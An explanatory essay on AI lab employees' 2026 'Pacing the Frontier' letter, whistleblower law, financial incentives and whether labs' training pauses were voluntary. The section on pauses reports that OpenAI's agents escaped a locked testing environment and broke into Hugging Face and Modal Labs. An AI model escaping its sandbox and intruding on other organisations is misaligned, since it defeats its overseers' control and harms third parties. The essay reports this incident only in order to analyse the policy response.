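On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a one-sentence statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. By 2 August, there were 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Those named in Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

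The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

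A letter signed by both a chief executive and his staff is little evidence of what the staff could win against him. The signatories also didn't threaten to withhold their work. If a few hundred researchers refused to work on a particular model, they could delay it by months, because their employers would struggle to replace them quickly. But the signatories were worried about AI development being automated, and the more it is automated, the less delay their refusal would cause.

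Employees have challenged particular uses of AI more directly. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. If one company refuses, the work can move to another, so staff at several companies need to act together to prevent this.

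Employees can also oversee their employers by reporting what they see. California's SB 53, most of which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns about catastrophic risk and forbids them to punish people who use it. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) summarises these rules, which protect an engineer who warns that a model is dangerous but don't oblige the company to stop the project.

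Money may keep employees quiet more effectively than fear of dismissal does. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Someone with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a long pause cut their value by 5 per cent. But anyone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign. The executives who signed the July letter presumably own more shares than most of their staff, but they asked for tools that could slow every company at once, which would cost each of them less than pausing alone.

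### Were the pauses a choice?

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

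These pauses are evidence against the strictest version of competitive necessity. Neither company would have stopped if a two-week pause were certain to put it behind for good. But such a short pause hardly tests whether a company could stop for a year while its rivals continued. OpenAI was also not choosing freely between speed and caution, because continuing after its agents had attacked other companies could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. The episode shows that companies respond to pressures other than competition, and that a serious accident can create them.

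Both companies were also pausing training, not declining to deploy a finished system. OpenAI's later decision to shelve a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence on deployment. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release it in October. Shelving the model lost OpenAI some revenue, but it still had other models to sell. A company with only one product might not have been able to afford this.

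Anthropic had already changed its policy in the opposite direction. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some of its training a few months later, which suggests that it could interrupt risky projects one at a time but thought that promising a general halt would put it at too great a competitive disadvantage.

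A government could remove much of that difficulty by binding every company in its market, but President Donald Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Even a willing American government would worry about developers in China, just as Anthropic worries about OpenAI. The tools requested in July might help. Notebookcheck describes the aim as a verifiable brake, meaning that outsiders could confirm whether a developer had slowed down. A company or country could then promise to pause if its rivals did too, and check that they had.
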